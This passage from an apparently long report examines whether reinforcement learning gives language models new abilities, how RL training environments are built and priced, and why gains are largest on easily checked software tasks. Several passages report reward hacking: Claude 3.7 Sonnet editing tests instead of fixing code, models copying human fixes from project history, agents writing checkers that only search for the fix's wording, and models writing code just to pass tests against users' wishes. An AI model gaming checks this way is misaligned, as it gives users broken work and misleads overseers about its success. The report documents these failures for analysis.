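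Benchmark leakage is harder to rule out. If a problem was in the pretraining data, the base model may recall the answer in one of 256 attempts and seem to reason better than it does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, lists contamination as one obstacle to settling the dispute. RL also has little to add on problems the base model already knows. Comparisons on well-known mathematics benchmarks are therefore biased towards finding that the base model's abilities limit what RL can achieve, even if none of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

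### Why pass@256 falls

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that RL may have taught a model something new even if its pass@256 falls. If a model solves a problem in 1 of 8 rollouts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Training on the problem can't raise that score further, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems whose few correct answers disappear during training.

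In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the last three quarters of a 20-epoch run raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in 8 rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The usual method compares attempts within a group, so it provides no training signal when they all fail. The researchers instead used a reward that makes failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for approaches the model has not tried.

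The explanation is convincing, but the gains are small. The full method matched or barely beat the base model's pass@256 on three of four benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The decline that Yue and colleagues found still looks at least partly avoidable, since stopping after 5 epochs recovered much of the loss.

### Prolonged training

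NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) was a prominent attempt to show that RL expands the range of problems a model can solve if training runs long enough. NVIDIA's researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for an unusually long time, took steps to keep its answers varied, and reported that it solved problems the starting model could not.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes NVIDIA researchers, tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL got 96% of questions right on the first attempt and the starting model got 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead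 at the largest number of attempts tested, so reinforcement learning did add some abilities, mostly outside mathematics.

The losses may be overstated. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts, while the first version of ProRL reached 83.3%. But 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the correct answer to any AIME question, and a model that has become more consistent gets fewer answers right by luck. The losses were also much smaller in larger models. Out of 2,950 questions, one 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 and lost 23.

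Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked at more models with far fewer attempts. He compared 20 RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they started from, and split each gain in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often after finishing.
- Reach is the gain on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

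With each model at its training token limit, finishing added an average of 1.7 points on physics problems, reliability added 2.6 and reach added 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only five held up when he resampled or read the answers. One test set included some contest problems newer than every model, so leaked answers probably don't explain the result.

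All these models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, so RL may have had less to add. Physics was also a very small part of most of their RL training. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that ordinary RL recipes for small models rarely produce new abilities.

### Problems the base model never solves

Some researchers choose tasks that the base model never solves, so rewarding only complete solutions would teach it nothing. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a programming experiment, the model first earned partial credit for each test its program passed. This gave the model a starting point for further learning, though its rate of full solutions remained below 1%. When training switched to rewarding only full solutions, the rate stayed there for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. By the end, pass@k was nearly 100 points higher than before training.

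That is hard to describe as making an existing success more frequent. However, the tasks came from a single family with one key strategy to find, and training required partial credit. Someone who stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that RL could not solve the tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that adding samples the model could already solve also helped, giving it skills that carried over to harder tasks it had always failed.

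In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined RL with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they found about 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in many attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran RL. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Some of this gain comes from distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found could expand a model's abilities. But the method needed very few examples, and companies can get them from people or stronger models.

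### Changing pretraining and RL separately

Nobody outside the companies that make them knows exactly what data most base models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then ran RL on problems of different lengths. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

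On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training only on problems of 17 to 20 operations did not help, because they were too far beyond the model's abilities. New abilities appeared when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were only slightly too hard.

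The models also needed some basic knowledge to build on. RL could not transfer arithmetic skills to a new kind of story when such stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the relevant pretraining data. When they made up 1%, RL extended the skills to problems of 20 operations, even though the pretraining data included only the simplest problems of that kind.

Mid-training, which continues pretraining on narrower data closer to the RL tasks, helped too. For the same compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the compute on RL worked best for those problems, while problems just beyond the pretraining range needed more mid-training. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL consistently improved pass@1, but more pretraining often improved pass@16 more than RL did.

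Experiments on combining skills have given conflicting results on how much a model must already know. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately through RL usually failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. RL therefore seems able to extend a way of combining skills, but practising each skill alone is often not enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL did not help at all with combined problems unless earlier training had included some, but notes that another experiment found the opposite.

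### Small improvements on long tasks

The distinction between reliability and new ability is much less clear on long tasks. If a task has $m$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, it completes the whole task with probability $q^m$. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this exponential decay to explain how RL can make previously unreachable problems solvable just by improving skills the model already has:

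| Chance of getting each step right | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 1 in 140 billion |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would not complete a 500-step task in any realistic number of attempts. At 99.9%, it would usually succeed on the first attempt, even though it could already do every step at 95%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model completes half the time, so better reliability alone could keep METR's time horizon doubling for a long while, if errors are independent and each one ruins the task.

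In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested RL on coding, database queries, tool use and a simple grid game. The model acts over several turns and sees the results, so it can notice a mistake and fix it, as real agents can. The RL models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of interaction might overcome the limits they found.

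The individual steps did not improve, however. From the same position, the RL model's next step was better than the starting model's only 47% of the time in coding and 43% in the game. After a deliberate mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%, and the RL model finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. Better recovery lets a model finish longer tasks, much as more accurate steps would, because a mistake it repairs no longer ruins the task. The RL model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed when there were too few turns to recover. The step-by-step comparisons used a model with only 4 billion parameters, but their tasks are closer to the work companies now train agents to do than answering a single mathematics problem is.

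### From small models to the frontier

Companies generally keep the base models behind their best systems private, so outside researchers can't repeat these tests at the frontier and can study only tiny training runs. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, or about 460,000 rollouts. DeepSeek's run used more than ten times as many, and even that was small compared with runs later in 2025. Yang found no clear link between the length of training and new abilities, but all of his models were trained far below that scale.

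Frontier models have since solved open mathematical problems, so RL can do more than retrieve solutions people have already written down. This does not refute the strictest form of the elicitation hypothesis, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text some probability. Even a very weak model "could" therefore write any proof. The useful version of the hypothesis concerns what a base model could do in a realistic number of attempts. The number of attempts needed grows fastest for long proofs, so a base model probably could not have found many of them that way. But frontier models also had better pretraining and much more computation to think with, so their success can't be attributed to RL alone.

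### What a ceiling would mean for speed

Even if RL could only bring out abilities the base model already had, it still had a lot of room to improve models in 2025. After 450 training steps, Yue and colleagues' model solved 28% of new problems on the first attempt, while its base model had solved 69% within 256 attempts. All six RL algorithms they compared fell more than 40 points short of that 69%. Closing the gap would match the effect of 256 times as much inference, which by Ord's exchange rates is worth about 40 times as much pretraining compute, or roughly 16 months of ordinary progress. This estimate is rough because his rates come mostly from longer answers rather than repeated attempts, and the 69% figure assumes a perfect way to pick out the right attempt. Each base model would also provide this gain only once, so progress would slow as companies used it up.

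If the ceiling rises with pretraining, RL can achieve more with each better base model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which the error left after long RL is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so four times the data would halve the error. RL would then remain a large part of progress, but in the long run it could not advance much faster than pretraining. Companies can also raise the ceiling by training the next model on solutions that an RL model found, as DeepSeek did with its specialist models.

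The experiments on short problems fit this picture best. Long tasks leave more room for faster progress. As a model improves, tasks that were far too hard become only slightly too hard, and RL can then use them to extend the model's abilities further. Nobody has found where that process stops. How fast it can go depends on pretraining, compute, and how quickly companies can produce tasks of the right difficulty.

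## What limits the supply of good training environments

Pretraining could draw on text already on the internet, but companies have to make most RL tasks from scratch. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 firms selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Demand for coding tasks was so strong that, they believed, buyers were acquiring defunct start-ups just to get more private code to build tasks from.

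### Building a coding task

Suppose the task is to fix a program that sorts dates wrongly when the year has only two digits. The model gets a prompt describing the bug and works on a copy of the program from before the bug was fixed, inside a container (a sealed set-up with all the other software the program needs). When the model finishes, the grader runs a set of hidden tests on its code.

Automated pipelines can make such tasks from the history of real projects. Kourabi and Patel describe one called SWE-rebench, which began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from the code-sharing site GitHub. It kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. The pipeline ran the tests before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test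 failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and no test that had passed before now failed. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 1 in 20 of the original pull requests. A second method, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working code and keeps those that make an existing test fail, so it can get many tasks out of one project.

Office work needs a different kind of environment, such as a working imitation of a website or a spreadsheet program. A simple website clone costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like the messaging tool Slack. One clone can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding container often supports only one. But a buggy clone is useless for training, and a researcher at an AI company told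 Barber and Denain that many clones are buggy.

### How environments fail

Programmers write tests mainly to catch future mistakes in their own code, and these tests are often too weak to grade someone else's code. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion from mid-2026, Ege Erdil gives the example of a pop-up window with a text box. A typical test opens the window, enters some text and clicks save. But a user may select the text by dragging the mouse and let go outside the window, which closes the window and loses the text. Models often write pop-ups with this fault, and the test doesn't catch it.

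Other tests check for things the prompt never mentioned. If a task is to add a box to a form, the test may check for the box under a hidden label that the original programmer chose. A model can pass only by guessing the label. Erdil thinks models have trained on many broken tasks like this, and have learned to guess what a test will check and neglect everything else. A bad environment can therefore do harm beyond wasting compute, because these habits are hard to remove afterwards. He says models keep writing code just to pass simple tests, even when users repeatedly tell them not to.

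Models also find ways to get the reward without doing the task. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests instead of fixing its code. Models have looked up the human solution in a project's later history. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to such tricks is the most important mark of a good environment and takes many rounds of checking to achieve.

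Even a task with a perfect grader is useful for only part of a model's development. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start. At 2%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance, so hard tasks need larger groups and more compute. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of RL for its Qwen-3 model, but each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. Patel and Kourabi point out that finding such questions took a lot of compute.

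The sellers told Barber and Denain that their main bottleneck was keeping quality high while making more tasks. One founder said the hard part was managing experts and checking their work, not finding them. Another difficulty was making sure contractors didn't have a language model do the job.

### Mechanize's case for a jump

If poor environments are holding RL back, fixing them might lead to a lot of progress at once. Mechanize, which sells environments to AI companies, argued this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Before GPT-3, developers adapted a language model to each narrow job, and the adapted model often failed at other jobs. GPT-3 showed that a model trained on enough varied text could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize thought RL in 2025 was still at the pre-GPT-3 stage and that much broader training would have a similar effect.

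The post measures how much training this would take by the time people would need to do the same tasks. It puts DeepSeek-R1's training at 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take one person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. Raising RL compute a thousandfold, to the level of the largest pretraining runs, would require about 6,000 years of tasks, which Mechanize rounded up to 10,000. That is roughly the labour that went into the video game *GTA V*.

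This estimate relies on Erdil's figure for R1's RL compute, but DeepSeek's published settings suggest that figure was about 40 times too high. With the lower figure, the same calculation gives about 240,000 years of tasks, unless companies spend more compute on each task. Mechanize was right that RL would need far more tasks than it had, but may have greatly understated how many.

To get good training environments, Mechanize proposed replication training, in which a model rebuilds an existing program, or one feature of it, from a detailed specification. The copy has to behave the same way as the original, so it can be checked against it. Mechanize admitted that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. It also doubted that replication training would teach management or open-ended planning.

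Two months later, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that companies would soon prefer fewer, better tasks. They expected a typical rollout to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of using Grok 4, and with 64 rollouts per task, one training run would spend

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

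on each task. If a company used the task in five runs, the total would be $2,400. Buying a $100 task would then save little money and waste a lot of compute, so they predicted that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within a year.

Mechanize stood to gain if companies believed this, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The least certain inputs are the price and the number of rollouts. API prices include a markup, which Greenblatt thought could easily be threefold. Erdil and colleagues took their figure of 64 rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports using 16. Removing a threefold markup and using 16 rollouts lowers the cost to $40 per run, or $200 over five runs. Harder tasks need more rollouts, so the original figure is still plausible for the hardest ones.

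The argument gives a company a reason to spend more on tasks as compute per task rises, but it doesn't show how much more capable the company's models would become. A large jump in capability would also require companies to have neglected the quality of their environments until then, but Greenblatt thought better environments were already part of the trend.

### What a billion dollars buys

Greenblatt also expected companies to spend heavily on environments. In September 2025 he estimated for Redwood Research that OpenAI was spending about $30 billion that year and Anthropic about $6 billion. If a company with a budget in the tens of billions spent a twentieth of it on environments, that could easily come to $1 billion, enough for 100,000 environments at $10,000 each or 10 million at $100 each. $100 pays for about an hour of a decent engineer's time, but engineers can often make many similar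 tasks in one batch, so even the $100 environments could draw on days of work.

He then compared this with the cost of training. With 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task at $0.10 to $1 each, compute would cost between $10 and $1,000 per task. He thought it reasonable to spend within a factor of ten of that on the task itself. His estimate of the cost per rollout was much lower than Mechanize's $7.50, partly because he expected companies to train on many smaller tasks as well as the hardest ones. He thought Mechanize had overstated by 10x or more what companies would soon pay for an average environment.

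Market prices in early 2026 were between the two forecasts. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and rarely as much as $20,000 for very complex software work. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. By mid-2026, Mechanize's staff were saying that companies buy cheaper tasks in bulk for training and pay more for the tasks they use to evaluate models. Erdil explained that a typical run uses each training task only a couple of times, because repetition makes the model generalise less well. The compute used per task is therefore fairly small, which weakens his earlier case for expensive training tasks.

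Greenblatt's total was also about right. According to a report that Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. That was much more than a twentieth of Anthropic's budget, at least its 2025 budget. At the prices Barber and Denain found, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. At Mechanize's $2,400 of compute per task, training on all of them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for all its research and development in 2026, so a billion dollars' worth of good tasks could occupy a large part of even the biggest company's research compute. Supply was therefore limited less by money than by the difficulty of finding enough people and processes that could make good tasks.

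### Environments built by AI

AI systems could remove that limit by building the environments themselves. Greenblatt expected their contribution to grow gradually, because even a model that can't build an excellent environment alone can help people build mediocre ones. He thought this help probably had a substantial effect in 2025. Some people instead expected a sudden acceleration once models became good enough, but he saw no reason to expect such a threshold.

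He also estimated when models might do most of the work of building environments, with people only making suggestions. Engineers take perhaps a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so he guessed that a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability. He expected models to reach that point in about three years, around 2028. One reader of his post thought he gave too little weight to the possibility that models would bootstrap themselves this way.

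The number of AI-built environments has since grown quickly. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2 in late 2025. Two months later, *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) described how a team at Alibaba had built 807,693. The team started with 33 million pull requests, filtered these to about a million, and gave each one to an AI agent. The agent installed the project, wrote a script to check the fix, ran the script on the broken and repaired versions, and tried again if the results were the same. On a test set, retrying raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

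The agents also cheated by writing some scripts that searched the code for the words of the human fix without running it. These scripts would have rejected a correct solution with different wording and could have accepted a broken one with the right words. About 1 in 12 of the Claude Opus 4.5 scripts that could tell the two versions apart worked this way. Chen and colleagues added a second model to catch them, but the finished collection still had vague prompts, faulty containers and tests that didn't match their tasks. The model they used to judge quality agreed with people only 79% of the time.

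Their comparison of builders is also evidence against a strong feedback loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built valid environments 67% of the time, compared with 76% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. A small model that the team trained specifically for this job did best, at 78%. A generally better model doesn't necessarily build better environments, at least when its developer hasn't trained it to build them.

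Better procedures have greatly increased the supply of environments. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes tools that reduce trial and error during installation. They raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%, or about 3.5 times as many environments for the same number of attempts, and the project built more than 100,000. *MEnvAgent* (2026) reports an 8.6% improvement in how often builds produce tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, while taking 43% less time, partly by adapting old environments. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments built with similar methods, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports about 800,000 tasks.

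These totals are weak evidence of quality. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of quality, using a method that needs no record of past bugs or fixes. An AI agent picks a feature in a working program, removes the feature's code, and writes a description of what it should do. The agent then runs the original program to get the correct results for the tests. This is close to Mechanize's replication training, except that AI agents do the work that Mechanize expected to require full-time experts.

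Much of the effort goes into rejecting bad tasks. Ye and colleagues run each task in six fresh containers, where the program with code deleted must fail twice and the original must pass four times. An agent then tries to cheat by searching for leftover copies of the deleted code. Next, a coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewer checks whether the tests judged those attempts correctly. Finally, a strong model makes several attempts, and the task is kept only if some succeed and some fail. This left 5,545 training tasks.

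Ye and colleagues used these to train MiMo-V2.5, a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi. Scores rose on all five outside benchmarks, including the first three here:

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Repairing software | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs (share passing at least 95% of tests) | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Working through a command line | 63.7% | 72.2% |
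| CodeMidas's own test set | Rebuilding removed features | 35.0% | 44.7% |

Training on a random 3,000 of the filtered tasks produced a better model than training on about 8,000 tasks made without the cleaning and filtering, on all three benchmarks where the team compared them. Training on all 5,545 filtered tasks did better still, so both quality and quantity helped. The study doesn't compare its tasks with ones that people made, so we can't tell from it whether AI-built environments are as good as those that companies buy.

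Tasks built from existing code can also be harder than tasks a model invents. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model invents a task in one go, other models of similar ability can often solve it, because only the wording is difficult. CodeMidas starts with a solution that human programmers wrote, so the task can be harder than anything the model building it could solve. In principle, this lets a model make useful training material for a better successor. But half of the reference solutions changed 142 lines or fewer, so these tasks are far smaller than the month-long projects Mechanize had in mind.

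In mid-2026, models were still bad at anticipating unusual ways in which software can go wrong, which a good grader for a training environment has to do. The weakness shows in longer projects such as Mechanize's GBA Eval, which gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance console. The model can compare its work with a perfect reference emulator at any time. The models Mechanize tested mostly checked whether games started and never really played them, so their emulators usually booted well and then failed during play.

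By August 2026, Greenblatt was saying that companies used huge amounts of AI labour to build environments, and that models were quite good at it when given an idea of what to make. At least for ordinary coding tasks, this is close to what he had expected around 2028. METR's chart can't show whether models had also reached the time horizon he thought necessary, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Broader tests suggest that people still have to supervise the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from its office. Greenblatt's prediction of a gradual effect has been more accurate than his timetable.

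### Human experts or better know-how

If AI can take over most of the work of building environments, faster AI research could also speed up their supply, but if progress depends on human experts, their time will limit it. Ryan Greenblatt and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about this in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*.

Patel argued that models had become so good at coding in large part because a data industry worth tens of billions of dollars had turned expert judgement into environments and worked examples. He thought it would have been very difficult to improve GPT-3.5 at coding in 2022 without human experts. Greenblatt replied that environments were much better than in 2024 mainly because companies had learned which ones to make and how to structure them, and because AI did much of the building. He thought removing roughly the last two doublings of expert data would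 not have made a huge difference.

Patel cited the price of Mechanize as part of his evidence. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) had just reported that Google was discussing a deal with the company worth more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, added that investors including Patel had valued the company at $500 million in April. Under the proposed terms, Google would hire some of the staff and get a non-exclusive right to use the technology. In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the deal.

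This shows that skill at making environments is scarce and valuable. But Google was paying for a small team and its methods, which are closer to the know-how Greenblatt described than to a large supply of expert labour. The price also depended on how much Google wanted to catch up in coding, and a company that is behind may gain more from such a team than the leader would.

Greenblatt countered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Barber and Denain's figures suggest a similar ratio, though they compare Anthropic's planned spending on environments with OpenAI's spending on compute. If spending indicates importance, compute matters far more than data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

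Patel's analogy shows that an input can be essential even if it costs little, but not that more of it would make much difference. Suppose a company divides its spending well between compute and data, and each doubling of either input adds as much progress as the previous doubling of that input. If the company spends ten times as much on compute as on data, doubling the data is worth a tenth as much as doubling the compute, or about nine days of progress at the normal rate Greenblatt estimates. Losing the last two doublings of data would set the company back about 18 days, which fits his claim.

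This calculation assumes that extra compute can partly replace missing data. If it can't, and each unit of compute needs a fixed amount of data, then losing three-quarters of the data would leave three-quarters of the compute useless and delay progress by half a year. The actual delay is probably somewhere between these extremes, but the spending ratio alone isn't enough to determine where.

Patel also said that compute is easier to scale up than data. If companies want more good data than they can buy, the ratio understates the value of additional data. The interviews support Patel on this point, since one founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks limited the firm's revenue. But they support Greenblatt on the cause of the shortage, because the sellers found good management and quality control harder to get than experts.

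Patel and Greenblatt both proposed experiments. Patel was already working on his with a student, Jerry Han. They planned to train models with the best recipe from each year since 2019 on the best 2026 data, and then with the current recipe on each year's data. This would separate the gains from better data from the gains from better algorithms, but it would not settle the dispute. Greenblatt pointed out that pretraining data improved mostly because researchers learned how to choose and filter web text. That improvement would count as a gain from data, even though companies didn't get it by paying more experts.

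Greenblatt suggested comparing two ways of training a model after pretraining. In the first, Anthropic's Mythos 5 would build the whole process using current methods and internet data, with very little help from human experts. The second would use only 2024 methods but a great deal of expert data. He expected the first to do quite well, but he noted that the choice of model to train would matter because it isn't clear whether Mythos could produce a model better than itself.

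His test addresses the disagreement more directly, but it changes methods and expert data at the same time. Also testing current methods with many experts and old methods with few would show how much each change contributes and whether the effect of one depends on the other. Using Mythos as the builder could also bias the result. If Patel is right, much of its skill came from expert data in its training, so the version with few experts would still rely on experts' work.

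## Why gains are largest on tasks that are easy to check, and how far they carry over

Companies can make RL environments fastest for work that a program can grade, and models have improved most on that kind of work. By early 2026 the improvement was larger than Greenblatt had expected. In April he published an analysis for Redwood Research of what he had missed. The analysis concerns large software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, such as making an existing program run faster without changing its behavior.

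### Checking in training and checking on the job

Tasks that are easy to check are easier to use for RL. Greenblatt had long taken this into account, but he had underrated how much it helps that the model can check its own work on these tasks after training ends.

Suppose a company wants a tool that reads dates in every format found in its old records. A model can write a few thousand test dates with the right answers, run its program, see that 400 of them fail, fix one cause and run the tests again. A bad decision usually wastes one round of testing instead of the whole project, so the model can keep using more compute to improve the program for weeks. If the tests might be wrong, another copy of the model can write more. This works when tests are easy to write and quick to run, and when the model can improve the program one piece at a time.

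Greenblatt sorts tasks into three levels, shown here with added examples:

| Level | Example | Can the company check it in training? | Can the model check its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Rebuild a program that has thorough tests | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable only by the trainer | Predict the result of a costly experiment the company has already run | Yes | No |
| Hard to check | Choose a research project | Barely | Barely |

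In his experience, performance falls a lot when the model can't check its own work, and only a little more when the company can't check it either. He has no measurements to support this, but it affects how much of the gain to attribute to RL. A company can train on the prediction task as easily as on the rebuilding task, so a large difference in performance between them must come mostly from what the model can do while it works. RL probably still contributes by teaching models to respond well to failed tests. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, RL improved recovery from mistakes without improving the individual steps.

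### Twenty times METR's horizon

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these software tasks, given a budget of about what a person would cost. That was around 20x their horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought well over 100x was plausible. He had expected a gap of about 4x.

An error of 5x is 2.3 doublings of the horizon. That is about 8 months of progress at his new estimate of the 2025 doubling time, roughly 3.5 months, and 16 months at the long-run rate. Models were therefore roughly a year further ahead on this one kind of work than he had expected. This was one of his reasons for nearly doubling his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. But he also thought that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were 2x or 3x shorter than on METR's suite.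 A single model's horizon could then differ by 40x to 60x depending on the tasks chosen.

Part of his evidence came from his own trials. He wrote a scaffold, software that divides a project among many copies of a model and keeps them working, and gave it two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance. The models seemed to do 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One of the resulting programs came close to or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

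The code was poor in both trials. The models also chose their priorities badly and tended to declare themselves finished too early, so Greenblatt had to remind them to keep going. A year's work on a project that needs at least three years is at most a third of the project. The trials show that models can make months of progress on a huge task, but not that they can complete one.

Greenblatt didn't disclose the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates. In MirrorCode, a public benchmark that tests something similar, Epoch AI and METR let models work for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56%.

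### Why recovering from errors could make horizons accelerate

If every mistake ruins a task, a model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing only about 69 steps. Now suppose it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes. If it makes mistakes at a rate $e$ per step, the number of steps it can finish half the time is about

$$\frac{0.69}{e\,(1-r)}$$

With $e$ at 1%, this gives:

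| Mistakes repaired | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 80% | 346 |
| 85% | 462 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 95% | 1,386 |
| 99% | 6,931 |

Each five-point improvement in the repair rate lengthens the horizon more than the one before. Going from 80% to 85% adds a third to the horizon, going from 90% to 95% doubles it, and a model that repaired every mistake could work indefinitely. Greenblatt similarly argues that each doubling of the horizon eventually becomes easier than the last. He thinks progress on easily checked software tasks reached this stage earlier than he had expected, because failed tests make mistakes easy to spot.

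The acceleration in the horizon's growth depends on repair rates continuing to rise by about the same number of percentage points with each new model. If each model instead halves the share of mistakes left unrepaired, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace.

Many failures don't seem to come from this kind of accumulating error. One commenter on the post calculated that if they did, the horizon at 50% success would be about 6.6 times the horizon at 90%. Greenblatt expected a much larger gap. He thought that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person years, but would be 90% reliable only on tasks that take hours or days. The commenter suggested that some tasks include a part that needs judgement or a new idea, and Greenblatt roughly agreed. More testing won't help a model that doesn't know how to do that part.

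### Tasks that divide easily

Another commenter doubted that models had really achieved such long horizons, arguing that an enormous team could probably rebuild a program even if each person worked on it for only a few days and knew little about the rest. Each person would pick a failing test, look at how the original program behaves, fix that one thing without breaking the other tests, and leave. The team would write ugly code and get a lot wrong wherever the tests didn't cover the program's behavior. Models succeed and fail in much the same way.

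The commenter therefore proposed measuring the shortest stint that each member of such a team would need. On that measure, a project that takes one person a year might need a horizon of only a few days or a week. Searching for security flaws is also easy to divide, since people can look in different places. The commenter thought that for the longest tasks, how easily the work can be divided mattered more than companies' ability to do RL on it. They expected less impressive results on work that such a team couldn't do.

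Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a few days was a reasonable guess on the new measure. But a short horizon on that measure would indicate more capability than it used to. If many copies of a model can each do a week of useful work and pass it on, they may get a lot done together. Models are already very good at picking up a complicated project from written notes.

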